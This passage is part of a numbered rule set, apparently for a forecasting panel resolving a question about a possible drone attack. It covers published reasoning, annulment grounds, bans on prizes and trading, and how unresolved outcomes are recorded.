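7. The panellists publish their reasons, including how likely they think it is that such an attack would have come to light.
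8. The panel may annul the question if its wording proves faulty, but not because evidence is missing.
9. Nobody may forecast who has confidential information about these drones or the power to release it. There are no cash prizes, and nobody may trade on the result.
10. The public record shows A and B separately. If B resolves no, the entry reads "not established by the end of 2028", never "did not happen".
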